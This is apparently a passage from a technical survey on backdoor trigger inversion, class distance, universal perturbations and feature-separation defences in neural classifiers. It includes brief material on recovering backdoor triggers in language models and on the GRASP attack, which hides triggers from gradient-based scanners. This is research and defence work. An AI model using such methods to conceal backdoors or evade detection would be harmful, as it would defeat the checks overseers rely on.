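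On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch found for each network moved between 75.89% and 95.54% of the test images. The average was 88.31%. Success rates for other kinds of trigger varied widely:

- Replacing half of the image with half of an image from another class worked on 99.95% of images on average. This tells us little about how close the classes are, because the change is so large.
- Colour filters like those on Instagram worked on 67.99%.
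- WaNet triggers, which slightly warp the lines in an image, worked on only 31.50%. Tao and colleagues concluded that natural backdoors of this kind do not occur in practice.

Natural backdoors seem to come largely from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still had success rates above 70%. If each network had its own accidental weak spots, the triggers should not have transferred so well.

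Natural backdoors also occur in language classifiers. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean sentiment classifier's label for 90% of them. In each of 14 language classifiers, Tao and colleagues found a trigger of at most ten words with a success rate above 80%. The size of a text trigger is measured in words, so these distances cannot be compared with those for images.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran contests in detecting backdoored models through a large programme called TrojAI, which found weaker natural triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for patches that worked as triggers on the programme's clean traffic-sign models. Patches 48 pixels wide, placed in the background of a 256 by 256 image, worked reliably. With patches 16 pixels wide, which cover 0.4% of the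 image, the same share as the turtle-to-bird trigger, the median success rate was typically below 20%.

The two results are compatible. The TrojAI models had adversarial training of varying strength, which makes small triggers harder to find. The TrojAI patches were also fixed in the corner, while Neural Cleanse can put its changes wherever they work best. Reese and colleagues found that a patch's content mattered, since background patches of plain black or random noise had no effect at any size. They concluded that clean models have natural vulnerabilities, but that these are less reliable than the organisers' injected triggers, which almost always worked.

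### How stable the measurement is

Tao and colleagues tested the measurement by repeating it on the ResNet20 with 100 random sets of 100 images. The average distance was 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56, or about 8%. Deviations for individual pairs ranged from about 2 to 7. The gap of 38 between the two directions for car and ship is far larger than these deviations. But a single measurement could easily put dog to cat and cat to dog in the wrong order, because the gap between them is only 6.

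With 200 images in each set, the average rose to 61.31, while the standard deviation hardly changed (4.50). On SVHN the average rose from 69.25 to 73.43. Larger sets probably give larger distances because a trigger can depend on peculiarities of the images it has to move, which is harder with more images. A distance measured on 100 images is therefore probably too small for the whole class. Tao and colleagues tried only two set sizes, so their results do not show where the increase stops.

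Which class looks closest can also depend on how long the search runs. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) tracks the size of the smallest trigger found for each target class as the search proceeds. In one poisoned model, the attacker's target class had the smallest trigger after the first round. In another, its trigger was still larger than those of many other classes several rounds later, and became the smallest only after that.

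The choice of inversion method has a much larger effect. Tao and colleagues measured one normally trained CIFAR-10 model, a Network in Network, with two inversion methods, Neural Cleanse and ABS. The average distance was 60.67 with Neural Cleanse and 166.12 with ABS. The distances differ because Neural Cleanse can blend the pattern with the image, while ABS either replaces a pixel completely or leaves it alone. For example, a trigger that blends 200 values at a strength of 0.3 has a mask size of 60, but replacing the same 200 values completely would give a size of 200.

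The two methods agreed better on the order of models. Tao and colleagues compared the original network with three retrained versions, and both methods ranked the four in the same order. But the size of the improvements differed a lot. One kind of retraining raised the distance of the average pair by 14% when measured with Neural Cleanse and by 86% when measured with ABS. Four versions of one network are too few to show that the rankings will usually agree.

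A better search can find smaller triggers in the same model. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) directly minimised the changes to individual pixels instead of using a mask. Their triggers changed fewer pixels and had higher success rates than those found by earlier methods.

A class distance therefore depends on both the model and the search method. Two distances are comparable only if they were measured with the same inversion method, flip rate, number of images and length of search. For example, Neural Cleanse could give a distance of 60 and ABS a distance of 160 for the same network.

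### Wider families of triggers

The definition allows any transformation, but Neural Cleanse searches only for one mask and one pattern. A colour filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original colour, so a patch needs a very large mask to imitate it. Two classes can therefore be far apart when the distance is measured with patches but close together when it is measured with filters.

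Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters for finding injected backdoors. For each kind of trigger, they ran several inversion methods on 20 poisoned models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Neural Cleanse classified 88% of the models correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on all classes, but only 55% and 45% for two Instagram filters and 65% for WaNet. For WaNet, the patch it found was so large that it resembled natural features of the target class. A version of ABS that searches for filters reached 90% on one filter but only 60% on the other, because it models a filter as a linear change of colour.

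Neural Cleanse also did badly, at 53%, on patches that moved only one class. It can search for patches, but it normally looks for one that moves all classes at once. Measuring class distance avoids this problem by running Neural Cleanse separately on every pair of classes.

In their study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues widened the search to include triggers whose mask and pattern vary from image to image, as long as one fixed function produces them all. For changes to the whole image, a detector converts the image into features with an existing encoder, alters them with a small trainable layer and converts them back into an image. The authors also measure size differently for each type of trigger, using the number of pixels changed for a patch, the largest change to any pixel for a faint blend, the L2 norm for a warp and the L2 norm in a space of image features for a filter. Each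 measure in effect gives a different class distance for the same pair of classes.

Across the 56 models, these detectors found 315 natural backdoors. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and a third method, DualTanh, found 65, all of them patches. The framework also led the team to a kind of trigger they had not seen in earlier attacks. It alters an image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it, and looks like raindrops or ripples. Its average success rate on 20 clean models was 89.40%.

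Someone still has to choose the family of triggers before such a search begins. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, let the optimisation choose it as well. Their formula is

x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t ),

where φ converts the image into another space, *t* is the pattern there and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ changes nothing, this is the ordinary patch formula. Two neural networks stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, and the search trains them together with the mask and the pattern. Without further limits, the search could find a general transformation that has nothing to do with a backdoor. UNICORN therefore requires that the two networks together nearly reproduce the original image, that the mask is small and that the altered image looks similar to the original. It also requires that the activations caused by the trigger produce the target label whatever else is in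 the image.

UNICORN's triggers had an average success rate of 95.60% over eight kinds of attack, including patches, filters and WaNet. However, the search learns a new φ for each model, so mask size may not be comparable between models as a measure of distance. Some triggers may have no suitable distance at all, since one cannot always name a distance in which a spatial transformation such as WaNet makes only a small change (*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, 2026).

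Other recent methods extend inversion to models that earlier methods could not search. DeBackdoor, which *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes, needs only a model's outputs and less than 1% of the training data. It searches a large set of possible shapes, patches and blends. *InverTune* (2025) searches CLIP models, which match images with captions. It still uses a mask and pattern, but can also recover triggers spread over the whole image. Reese and colleagues describe TIJO, which handles backdoors that need one trigger in an image and another in the accompanying text, and searches for both at once.

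Text is harder to search because words are discrete, and an optimiser cannot change one slightly. PICCOLO, another method from the TrojAI programme, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searches language models directly over tokens, the words or pieces of words that these models process. It recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" much more accurately than earlier methods, several of which could only recover a one-token trigger in some of the tests.

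Any small trigger that works is enough to measure class distance, but recovering the attacker's own trigger is a stricter goal. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) separates the two tasks because patterns quite unlike the injected trigger can activate the same backdoor. The distinction matters for repair because, as *Isolate Trigger* (2025) warns, when an attacker hides the trigger among features of the original class, an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead.

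An attacker can also make any working trigger harder to find. In an ordinary backdoored model, patterns close to the injected trigger often work too, and gradient descent can use them to approach it. An attack called GRASP trains the model so that fewer of these nearby patterns work, which hides the trigger from gradient-based searches while leaving the backdoor almost as effective. The measured class distance can then be large even though the attacker has a small working trigger.

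## How the sample measure and the class measure are related

Tao and colleagues distinguish class distance from earlier measures, such as the sample margin, in two ways. Class distance is a property of a set of samples, which they describe as the distance from the centre of mass of a class to the decision boundary, while a margin is measured from a single sample. Class distance also does not measure robustness to adversarial examples, because individual samples can be close to the boundary even if the class as a whole is far from it. They consider the two kinds of measure complementary.

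### The effect of requiring a shared pattern

The definition of class distance averages the size of the change over a class, but this average alone does not separate it from a margin. Suppose the transformation T can be any function at all. It can then treat each image separately and move it by the smallest change that produces the label *b*. No other transformation does better on any image, so none does better on average, and

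‖a → b‖ = E [ m_b(x) ], with x in class a,

where m_b(x) is the targeted margin of x for class *b*. Without a restriction on T, class distance is just the mean targeted margin.

Class distance is a different measure because it requires all the images to share one pattern. Tao and colleagues impose this requirement by considering only static triggers, which do not depend on the image. For example, if three samples have targeted margins of 1, 2 and 6, an unrestricted transformation can move them all into the target class with an average change of 3. A single shift that moves all three must have a size of at least 6, and may need to be much larger.

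Many families of triggers lie between these extremes, and widening the family cannot increase the distance. In *DECK*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) study triggers that alter the whole image through a small trainable layer between an encoder and a decoder. The same layer is used for every image, but it changes the pixels of each image differently. If the layer could compute any function, the search would become an adversarial attack on each image, and the distance would again be a mean margin.

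### Margins set a lower limit on class distance

Suppose that adding a fixed change *v* to the samples of class *a* gives a share *q* of them the label *b*. For each of these samples, *v* is one of the changes that produce the label *b*. The targeted margin is the size of the smallest such change, so m_b(x) ≤ ‖v‖. At least a share *q* of the class therefore has targeted margins no larger than ‖v‖, which means that

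‖v‖ ≥ Q_q(m_b).

Q_q is the *q*-quantile of the margins, the smallest value such that at least a share *q* of them are at or below it. The inequality holds for any classifier and any norm, provided both sides use the same norm. For example, a shared change that flips 90% of the samples must be at least as large as the 90th percentile of the targeted margins.

A patch changes each image by a different amount, but the inequality still applies to the L1 size of its mask. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, no entry of the change m ⊙ (δ − x) is larger in magnitude than the matching entry of the mask, so the L1 size of the change is at most ‖m‖₁ for every image. The turtle-to-bird trigger of size 615 also shows that more than 90% of those turtles had an L1 targeted margin of 615 or less.

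*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses a similar ordering for the loss at a fixed attack size. An attacker who can choose a separate change for each image can raise the average loss at least as much as one who must use the same change for all images. Attacks that share a change among small groups of images fall in between. Larger groups typically give a much better estimate of the damage a universal change can do, with almost the same amount of computation as ordinary PGD. With small groups, the changes overfit to the images in the group.

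### Small margins without a small trigger

The inequality does not hold in reverse, because samples can be close to the boundary in different directions. For example, a class might occupy the interval from −1 to 1, with the other class on both sides. Half its samples are at −0.9 and half at 0.9, so every sample has a margin of 0.1. A shift of 0.1 to the right moves half of them across the boundary, but moving 90% of them across requires a shift of 1.9, which is 19 times the margin.

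Samples can differ in more directions when there are more dimensions. If each of 100 samples crosses the boundary when a different coordinate rises by 1, all the L2 margins are 1. But a shared change that moves 90 of the samples must raise 90 coordinates by 1, so its L2 size is √90, or about 9.5. Its L-infinity size is 1, the same as each sample's margin in that norm. The norm therefore affects how much harder it is to move a class than a single sample.

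A partial converse holds if the directions are related. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, assume that every sample has an L2 margin of 1, that the boundary is roughly flat near each sample, and that the shortest paths to the boundary all lie in a space of *m* dimensions. They prove that for any share η there is a vector *v* of size at most

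√(e·m) / η, where e ≈ 2.718,

such that either adding or subtracting *v* changes the label of at least 1 − η of the samples. The proof draws *v* at random from the *m*-dimensional space and shows that it works on a share 1 − η on average. Some vector must do at least as well as the average.

For *m* = 100 and η = 0.1, this limit is 165, far more than the 9.5 needed in the example above. The theorem is more useful for showing how the size grows with *m* than for predicting it. It also does not specify the new label, and it lets the sign of *v* vary between samples. With a two-class linear classifier, a single direction can fool every sample if the sign can vary, but a vector with a fixed sign fools only samples on one side of the boundary.

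In a linear classifier with *L* classes, the shortest paths lie in at most *L* − 1 dimensions, so shared changes can be small. In deep networks they spread over more dimensions than there are classes, and the flat model then fails to explain why such small universal perturbations work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute these perturbations to curvature. If the boundary bends towards the samples with a curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared *m*-dimensional space, they show that a shared change of size about

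1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

is enough. In the flat model, extra dimensions raise the limit on the attacker's change, but here they lower it.

To test this, they used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundary of a small CIFAR-10 network curved most on average. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images. Their 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to change about as many labels. Random vectors from the space spanned by the shortest paths changed fewer.

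*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that the boundaries between classes are largely linear. This is compatible with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published results in 2016 that give a rough idea of how much the two measures differ in practice. They estimated that for most ImageNet images, the sample margin multiplied by √d is about 20,000 on the 0–255 scale, where *d* is the number of pixel values. Since *d* is about 150,000, the margin is about 50. A universal perturbation with an L2 size of 2,000, about 40 times a typical margin, changed 85% of the labels on the network CaffeNet. The true ratio may be lower, since their algorithm does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

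A random vector of the same size changed only 10% of the labels, while one drawn from a 100-dimensional space that contained most of the shortest paths changed 38%. The paths are therefore related enough to help an attacker, but a trigger still has to be much larger than a change made for one image.

### A two-class example

An example with two normally distributed classes in a plane can test whether class distance is the distance from a centre of mass to the boundary. The class means are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 horizontally and 2 vertically. The boundary is a straight line through the origin.

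The most efficient shared change is at right angles to the boundary. It moves a sample across if the sample's own distance is no larger than the change. The class distance at flip rate *q* is therefore the *q*-quantile of the samples' distances, so the quantile inequality becomes an equality:

class distance = (distance from mean to boundary) + z × (standard deviation at right angles to the boundary).

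Here *z* is 0 at a flip rate of 50% and 1.28 at 90%. For a vertical boundary, the 90% distance is 2 + 1.28 × 0.5 = 2.64. If the boundary tilts by 45 degrees, the mean is 1.41 from the boundary, but the standard deviation perpendicular to it rises to √((0.25 + 4)/2) = 1.46. The 90% distance is then 1.41 + 1.28 × 1.46 = 3.28. By symmetry, the distances are the same in both directions.

| Tilt from vertical | Distance, 50% flip rate | Distance, 90% flip rate | Clean error | Accuracy under L2 changes up to 1 |
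|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 2.64 | 0.003% | 97.7% |
| 20° | 1.88 | 2.94 | 1.2% | 85.5% |
| 45° | 1.41 | 3.28 | 16.6% | 61.2% |
| 90° | 0 | 2.56 | 50% | 30.9% |

At a flip rate of 50%, class distance equals the distance from the mean to the boundary, and the vertical boundary is best. At 90%, the flip rate Tao and colleagues used, the 45-degree boundary has a larger class distance even though it misclassifies one sample in six. Tilting the boundary moves it closer to the mean but further from the most distant samples, which a trigger must also move to reach 90%.

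A horizontal boundary is no more accurate than guessing, but its 90% distance is almost as large as that of the vertical one. Class distance therefore means little without the model's accuracy. The hardening objective of Tao and colleagues requires high accuracy as well as large distances, which rules out the last two rows. However, a 20-degree tilt lowers clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. It raises the class distance by 11% and lowers robust accuracy by 12 points, so the two measures can move in opposite directions even in a linear classifier.

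### When a perpendicular boundary is best

In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues say that the distance between two classes is largest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining their centres. They call this provable but do not include a proof. The claim holds for L2 distance at a flip rate of 50% if the boundary is flat, each class is symmetric about its centre, and both centres are on the correct side of it.

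1. Write the boundary as w · x + t = 0 with ‖w‖₂ = 1, and let class *b* be on the positive side. The centres are c_a and c_b.
2. Because each class is symmetric, the median of w · x + t over its samples is the value at its centre. At a 50% flip rate, then, ‖a → b‖ = −(w · c_a + t) and ‖b → a‖ = w · c_b + t.
3. Adding the two gives w · (c_b − c_a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖c_b − c_a‖₂, and it reaches that value only if w points from c_a to c_b. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line joining the centres.

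The position of the boundary, *t*, cancels out. In the earlier example with centres at 0 and 10, moving the boundary from 3 to 5 leaves the total at 10 but makes the smaller distance as large as possible.

For normally distributed classes, a higher flip rate adds *z* times each class's standard deviation, measured at right angles to the boundary. If each class has the same spread in every direction, this addition doesn't depend on the boundary's direction, so the perpendicular boundary is still best. Otherwise, a tilt towards a direction of greater spread can increase the total. In the two-class example, some tilt is better than none at any flip rate above about 61%.

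Symmetry is necessary too. If 80% of a class is at distance 1 from the boundary and 20% is at distance 11, the centre is at distance 3. A trigger of size 1 is enough for a flip rate of 50%, but a flip rate of 90% requires a trigger of size 11, so the class distance differs from the distance to the centre at both rates.

The result also depends on the norm. Tao and colleagues measure triggers by the L1 size of the mask. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* gives a dual-norm formula for the distance to a flat boundary, and for L1 this distance is the score gap divided by the largest absolute entry of w. Suppose the centres differ by (3, 1). A boundary perpendicular to the line between them has w proportional to (3, 1), and the L1 distances from the two centres to the boundary add up to 10/3. With w proportional to (1, 1), they add up to 4. The perpendicular boundary is therefore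 not generally the best one for L1 distances, even at a 50% flip rate.

### What happens when one measure is trained

Tao and colleagues trained networks to raise each measure separately. Their hardening method trains a model on triggers found between pairs of its classes. They used PGD for adversarial training and to measure robustness, with L-infinity limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. The table combines their results with the robust accuracies in *DECK*, which Tao and colleagues measured on the same models.

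| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet20, ordinary | 91.52% | 0.00% | 53.49 |
| Hardened | 90.34% | 0.00% | 109.70 |
| Adversarially trained | 74.87% | 42.80% | 209.59 |
| Adversarially trained, then hardened | 74.04% | 43.00% | 270.57 |
| SVHN ResNet32, ordinary | 95.15% | 0.20% | 55.11 |
| Hardened | 94.49% | 7.90% | 160.65 |
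| Adversarially trained | 92.94% | 58.30% | 78.27 |
| Adversarially trained, then hardened | 92.52% | 58.90% | 137.68 |

Adversarial training raised class distance in all nine networks tested, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10 and LISA, a set of US traffic signs, distances became three to four times as large, and clean accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points. On SVHN and the German traffic signs of GTSRB, distances rose by only about 40% to 55%, and accuracy fell by two to four points. The attack limit cannot fully explain the difference, because it was almost the same for CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB. The loss of accuracy may account for some of the larger gains, as in the two-class example, but the networks that lost the most accuracy were also trained on different datasets from the rest.

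In the other direction, Tao and colleagues report that hardening the ordinary ResNet20 left its robustness unchanged. This is weak evidence that the measures are independent, because robust accuracy under PGD was 0% before and after, so the test could not have detected an increase that left margins below 8/255.

Adversarially trained models are a better test because their robust accuracy can rise or fall. In the ResNet20, hardening raised class distance by about 30% and robust accuracy by 0.2 points. Across all nine adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points, mostly because of gains of 4.4 and 6.1 points on the two LISA networks. Those two gains probably come more from the additional training than from the increase in class distance. On the network where hardening raised class distance by 35% and robust accuracy by 4.4 points, retraining with Neural Cleanse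 triggers raised class distance by only 11% but robust accuracy by 5.3 points.

The two measures differ most clearly on SVHN, where they give opposite rankings of two models. The hardened network had about twice the class distance of the adversarially trained network, but its robust accuracy was 7.9%, compared with 58.3%.

Tao and colleagues also trained networks against universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single change applied to many images, limited in L-infinity norm as in ordinary adversarial training. Across the five CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks in their main comparison, the average class distance rose only from 59.01 to 69.89, and the distance fell in two of the networks. They give two reasons for the small increase. A universal perturbation can move images to any wrong class, while a trigger must move them to a particular one. The L-infinity limit also rules out the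 large changes to a few pixels that make small triggers effective.

### Why a small patch can defeat an L-infinity-robust model

A linear classifier shows how much the choice of norm matters. A sample's L-infinity margin is then g/‖a‖₁, where *g* is the score gap and *a* is its gradient. Now suppose the attacker changes only *k* of the *d* pixel values, but each by the full range of 1. If these are the values with the largest gradients, the gap shrinks by at least (k/d)‖a‖₁. The attack therefore succeeds once

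k/d ≥ g/‖a‖₁.

The share of the image that the attacker has to change is no larger than the L-infinity margin. If a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 8/255, changing 97 of its 3,072 values, or about 32 pixels, is enough. The real number can be higher, because a value that starts at 0.5 can move by only 0.5. It can also be much lower if the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. Adversarial training usually reduces the gradient, so the attacker tends to need a larger patch, but a small one may still be enough.

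The adversarially trained SVHN network had this weakness. Its average class distance of 78.27 is equivalent to fully replacing 26 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and triggers of this size changed the label of at least 90% of the images they were tested on. In the PGD attack, 58.3% of images kept their label at a limit of 0.03. If the two groups of images are comparable, at least 48% of images must have withstood PGD but changed label under a trigger.

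The same problem arises between two versions of class distance. In *DECK*, Tao and colleagues measured triggers that alter the whole image by how much they changed the image's features in a separate, pretrained network. Hardening the ordinary ResNet20 against such triggers raised this distance from 22.62 to 34.60, but raised the patch distance only from 53.49 to 64.29. They compare the two distances to different norms in adversarial robustness, where protection in one norm does not guarantee protection in another.

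Hardening the SVHN ResNet32 against patches almost tripled its patch distance, from 55.11 to 160.65, but lowered its whole-image distance from 36.40 to 27.48. A third measurement, based on colour filters, also fell, from 23.30 to 11.20, which means the network had become easier to attack with a filter.

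## The distance between class centres inside a network

Tao and colleagues illustrate class distance with two clouds of points, each with a centre of mass. That picture fits a network's last hidden layer better than it fits pixel space, because in that layer the boundaries between classes are flat and images of one class tend to have similar activations. Many researchers have measured the distance between classes in that layer, and some have also trained networks to increase it, expecting that attackers would then have to change the image more.

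### Four measures on eight points

Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and each class has four images:

- Class A: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1)
- Class B: (7, 3), (1, −3), (5, −1), (3, 1)

The centroid of a class is the mean of its representations. Here the centroids are (0, 0) for A and (4, 0) for B, so the centroid distance is 4.

The spread of a class is usually measured as the root-mean-square distance of its samples from the centroid, which is √10, or about 3.16, for both classes. A stricter measure is the largest distance between any two samples of the class, which is 8.49 here.

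The Fisher ratio compares the gap between the classes with their spread along one chosen direction. It projects every sample onto that direction and computes

(difference between the class means)² / (variance of A + variance of B).

Along the line joining the centroids, this is 4²/(5 + 5) = 1.6.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread in every direction into account:

D = √( (c_A − c_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c_A − c_B) ).

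Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each activation varies and how strongly the two vary together. In the example, both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4, so D = √(80/9) = 2.98. D is the distance between the centroids after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the classes the same spread in every direction.

Whitening also gives the direction with the highest Fisher ratio, Σ⁻¹(c_B − c_A). Here that direction is proportional to (5, −4), and its ratio is D²/2 = 4.44. The classes overlap along the line between the centroids, where A runs from −3 to 3 and B from 1 to 7. But a flat boundary still separates them completely, because 5z₁ − 4z₂ is between −9 and 9 for every sample of A and between 11 and 29 for every sample of B.

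Multiplying every activation by 10 changes only two of the four measures.

| Measure | Original | Activations × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 4 | 40 |
| Spread | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| Fisher ratio, line between centroids | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.98 | 2.98 |

### Training losses that move the centres

Xiong and colleagues include learning representations with dense, well-separated classes among the practical ways to make models more robust. An influential example is Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, who blamed adversarial examples mainly on the closeness of different classes in the learned feature space. They gave each class a trainable centre w and added a second loss to the usual one. For a sample with representation f and label *y*, among *k* classes, it is

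‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ ), summed over j ≠ y.

The first term pulls the sample towards its own centre. The other two push it away from the other centres and push the centres away from each other.

Mirzaeian, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive-Gravity*, treat each class as a mass that repels the others. The force on centroid *i* from centroid *j* is

F = (σᵢσⱼ / d²)(cᵢ − cⱼ),

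where *d* is the distance between the centroids and σ is the spread of each class, so wide classes that are close together repel each other most. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the centroids of the current network.
2. Add up the forces on each centroid.
3. Move each centroid in the direction of its total force. The one with the largest force moves by a fixed distance G and the others by proportionally less.
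4. Train a copy of the network to classify the images and to bring their representations close to the new centroids.

The weight on the centroids in step 4 equals the previous network's accuracy. If that accuracy was 90%, the ordinary classification loss gets a weight of only 0.1. Mirzaeian and colleagues ran 50 rounds but used the CIFAR-10 network from the eighth round, which they chose partly for its resistance to PGD. The spread in the last layer kept growing over the rounds, although the training was meant to reduce it.

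*Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) fixes the class centres in advance. Its method, GCCS, has one output per class, and the target for class *i* is a normal distribution centred at 70 on output *i* and 0 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1. These centres form a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, and the distance between any two is 99 units. For each batch, the loss measures how far the mean and covariance of each class are from the target. One of its terms is a squared Mahalanobis distance, and another controls the tails of the distribution. The classifier picks the class with the largest output, which is the one with the nearest centre.

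Ali and colleagues checked the result by dividing the root-mean-square distance between samples of different classes by the root-mean-square distance between samples of the same class. This ratio is 1.34 for the eight points above, and would be about 22 for a network that matched the GCCS targets exactly on ten classes. On MNIST, it was 18.5 with GCCS and 3.1 with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.9 with GCCS and 1.7 with ordinary training for a ResNet-18, and 9.2 and 2.7 for a larger network.

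Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* that the ordinary softmax loss does not make classes compact. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two representations can be far apart and still give identical outputs. Their loss makes each class compact and moves its samples away from the flat boundaries of the last hidden layer. They prove that either aim alone can have trivial solutions that do not improve the model. For example, shrinking all activations makes every class more compact, and enlarging them moves every sample away from the boundary. They also train on noisy images and move each class's noisy cluster towards its clean one.

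The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that the first three groups reported. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on many slightly altered images.

| Training | Attack and L-infinity limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps, 0.03 | 27.2% |
| The same, with adversarial training | PGD, 10 steps, 0.03 | 46.7% |
| Adaptive-Gravity | PGD, 0.02 | 86.2% |
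| The same, with adversarial training on PGD | PGD, 0.02 | 90.5% |
| GCCS | PGD, 5 steps, 0.04 and above | about 85% |
| GCCS | SPSA, 50 steps, 0.02 | 57.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues report that networks trained with Gaussian noise made large gains over the baselines on other disturbances, such as random occlusion and reduced resolution. These gains are not evidence of robustness to attack, because a network can withstand large random disturbances and still have tiny sample margins.

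### Large gaps between features, small margins in pixels

An attacker changes pixels, so the distance between representations matters only relative to how much a change in pixels can move them. The earlier bound for score gaps also applies here. If a representation is at distance *g* from the decision boundary in its layer, and the network up to that layer has a Lipschitz constant of *L*, an attacker must change the image by at least *g/L* to cross the boundary. A distance of 10 with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 therefore guarantees a margin of only 0.01. The true margin may be larger, but the distance alone is not enough to establish that.

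Multiplying all the activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every label and every sample margin unchanged. The gap rises from 10 to 100 and the constant from 1,000 to 10,000, so the guarantee is still 0.01. This kind of rescaling lowers Mustafa and colleagues' loss. For a sample at its own centre, with one other class 4 units away, the loss falls from 0 − (4 + 4) = −8 to −80. Their theoretical guarantee also depends on how far an attack can move the representation.

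GCCS fixes the scale of its targets, but the network can still reach them by amplifying small differences between images. A sample at its target centre is 49.5 units from the nearest boundary. This distance guarantees an L2 margin of 0.5 only if the network's Lipschitz constant is 99 or less, and the loss does not limit that constant.

Measures that don't depend on scale can also be large when inputs are close to the decision boundary. Suppose an input is a single number, the two classes lie at −0.01 and 0.01, and the network computes tanh(1000x). The network maps the classes almost exactly to −1 and 1 and removes nearly all of any small variation within each class. The Fisher ratio and the Mahalanobis distance are then very large, although every sample is only about 0.01 from the boundary.

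A separation loss can therefore guarantee larger margins only if something also limits L. The noisy images used by Nguyen and colleagues partly limit L by penalising representations that move a lot under random changes, but an attacker chooses the direction of the change deliberately.

### What stronger attacks found

Very large scores can also leave PGD with little gradient to follow, as probably happened in the temperature experiments of Xuan and colleagues. For a sample of class *y*, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

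(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over i ≠ y,

where z are the scores and p the softmax probabilities. If p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0, and rounding in the computer can make the whole gradient exactly 0.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack partly to deal with this. One of its attacks maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

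DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the earlier scores of 2 for cat (the correct class), 1 for dog and −1 for bird, the DLR is −1/3. Multiplying the scores by 10 doesn't change it. The other three attacks are APGD on the cross-entropy loss, FAB and Square Attack. APGD adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients.

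Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences that had no random components and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The defences included one model by Mustafa and colleagues and two by Pang and colleagues. Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis centre loss (2020) pulls each sample towards one of a set of fixed, equally spaced centres, much like GCCS. The table compares these CIFAR-10 models with Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

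| Model | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Centre loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Centre loss and adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Adversarial training only | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

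AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both models without adversarial training to essentially zero. With the centre loss alone, APGD on the cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified, but the same algorithm on the DLR loss left none. Combining the centre loss with adversarial training gave about the same robust accuracy as adversarial training alone and a lower clean accuracy. The networks may differ in other ways, but these figures are no evidence that separating the centres added robustness.

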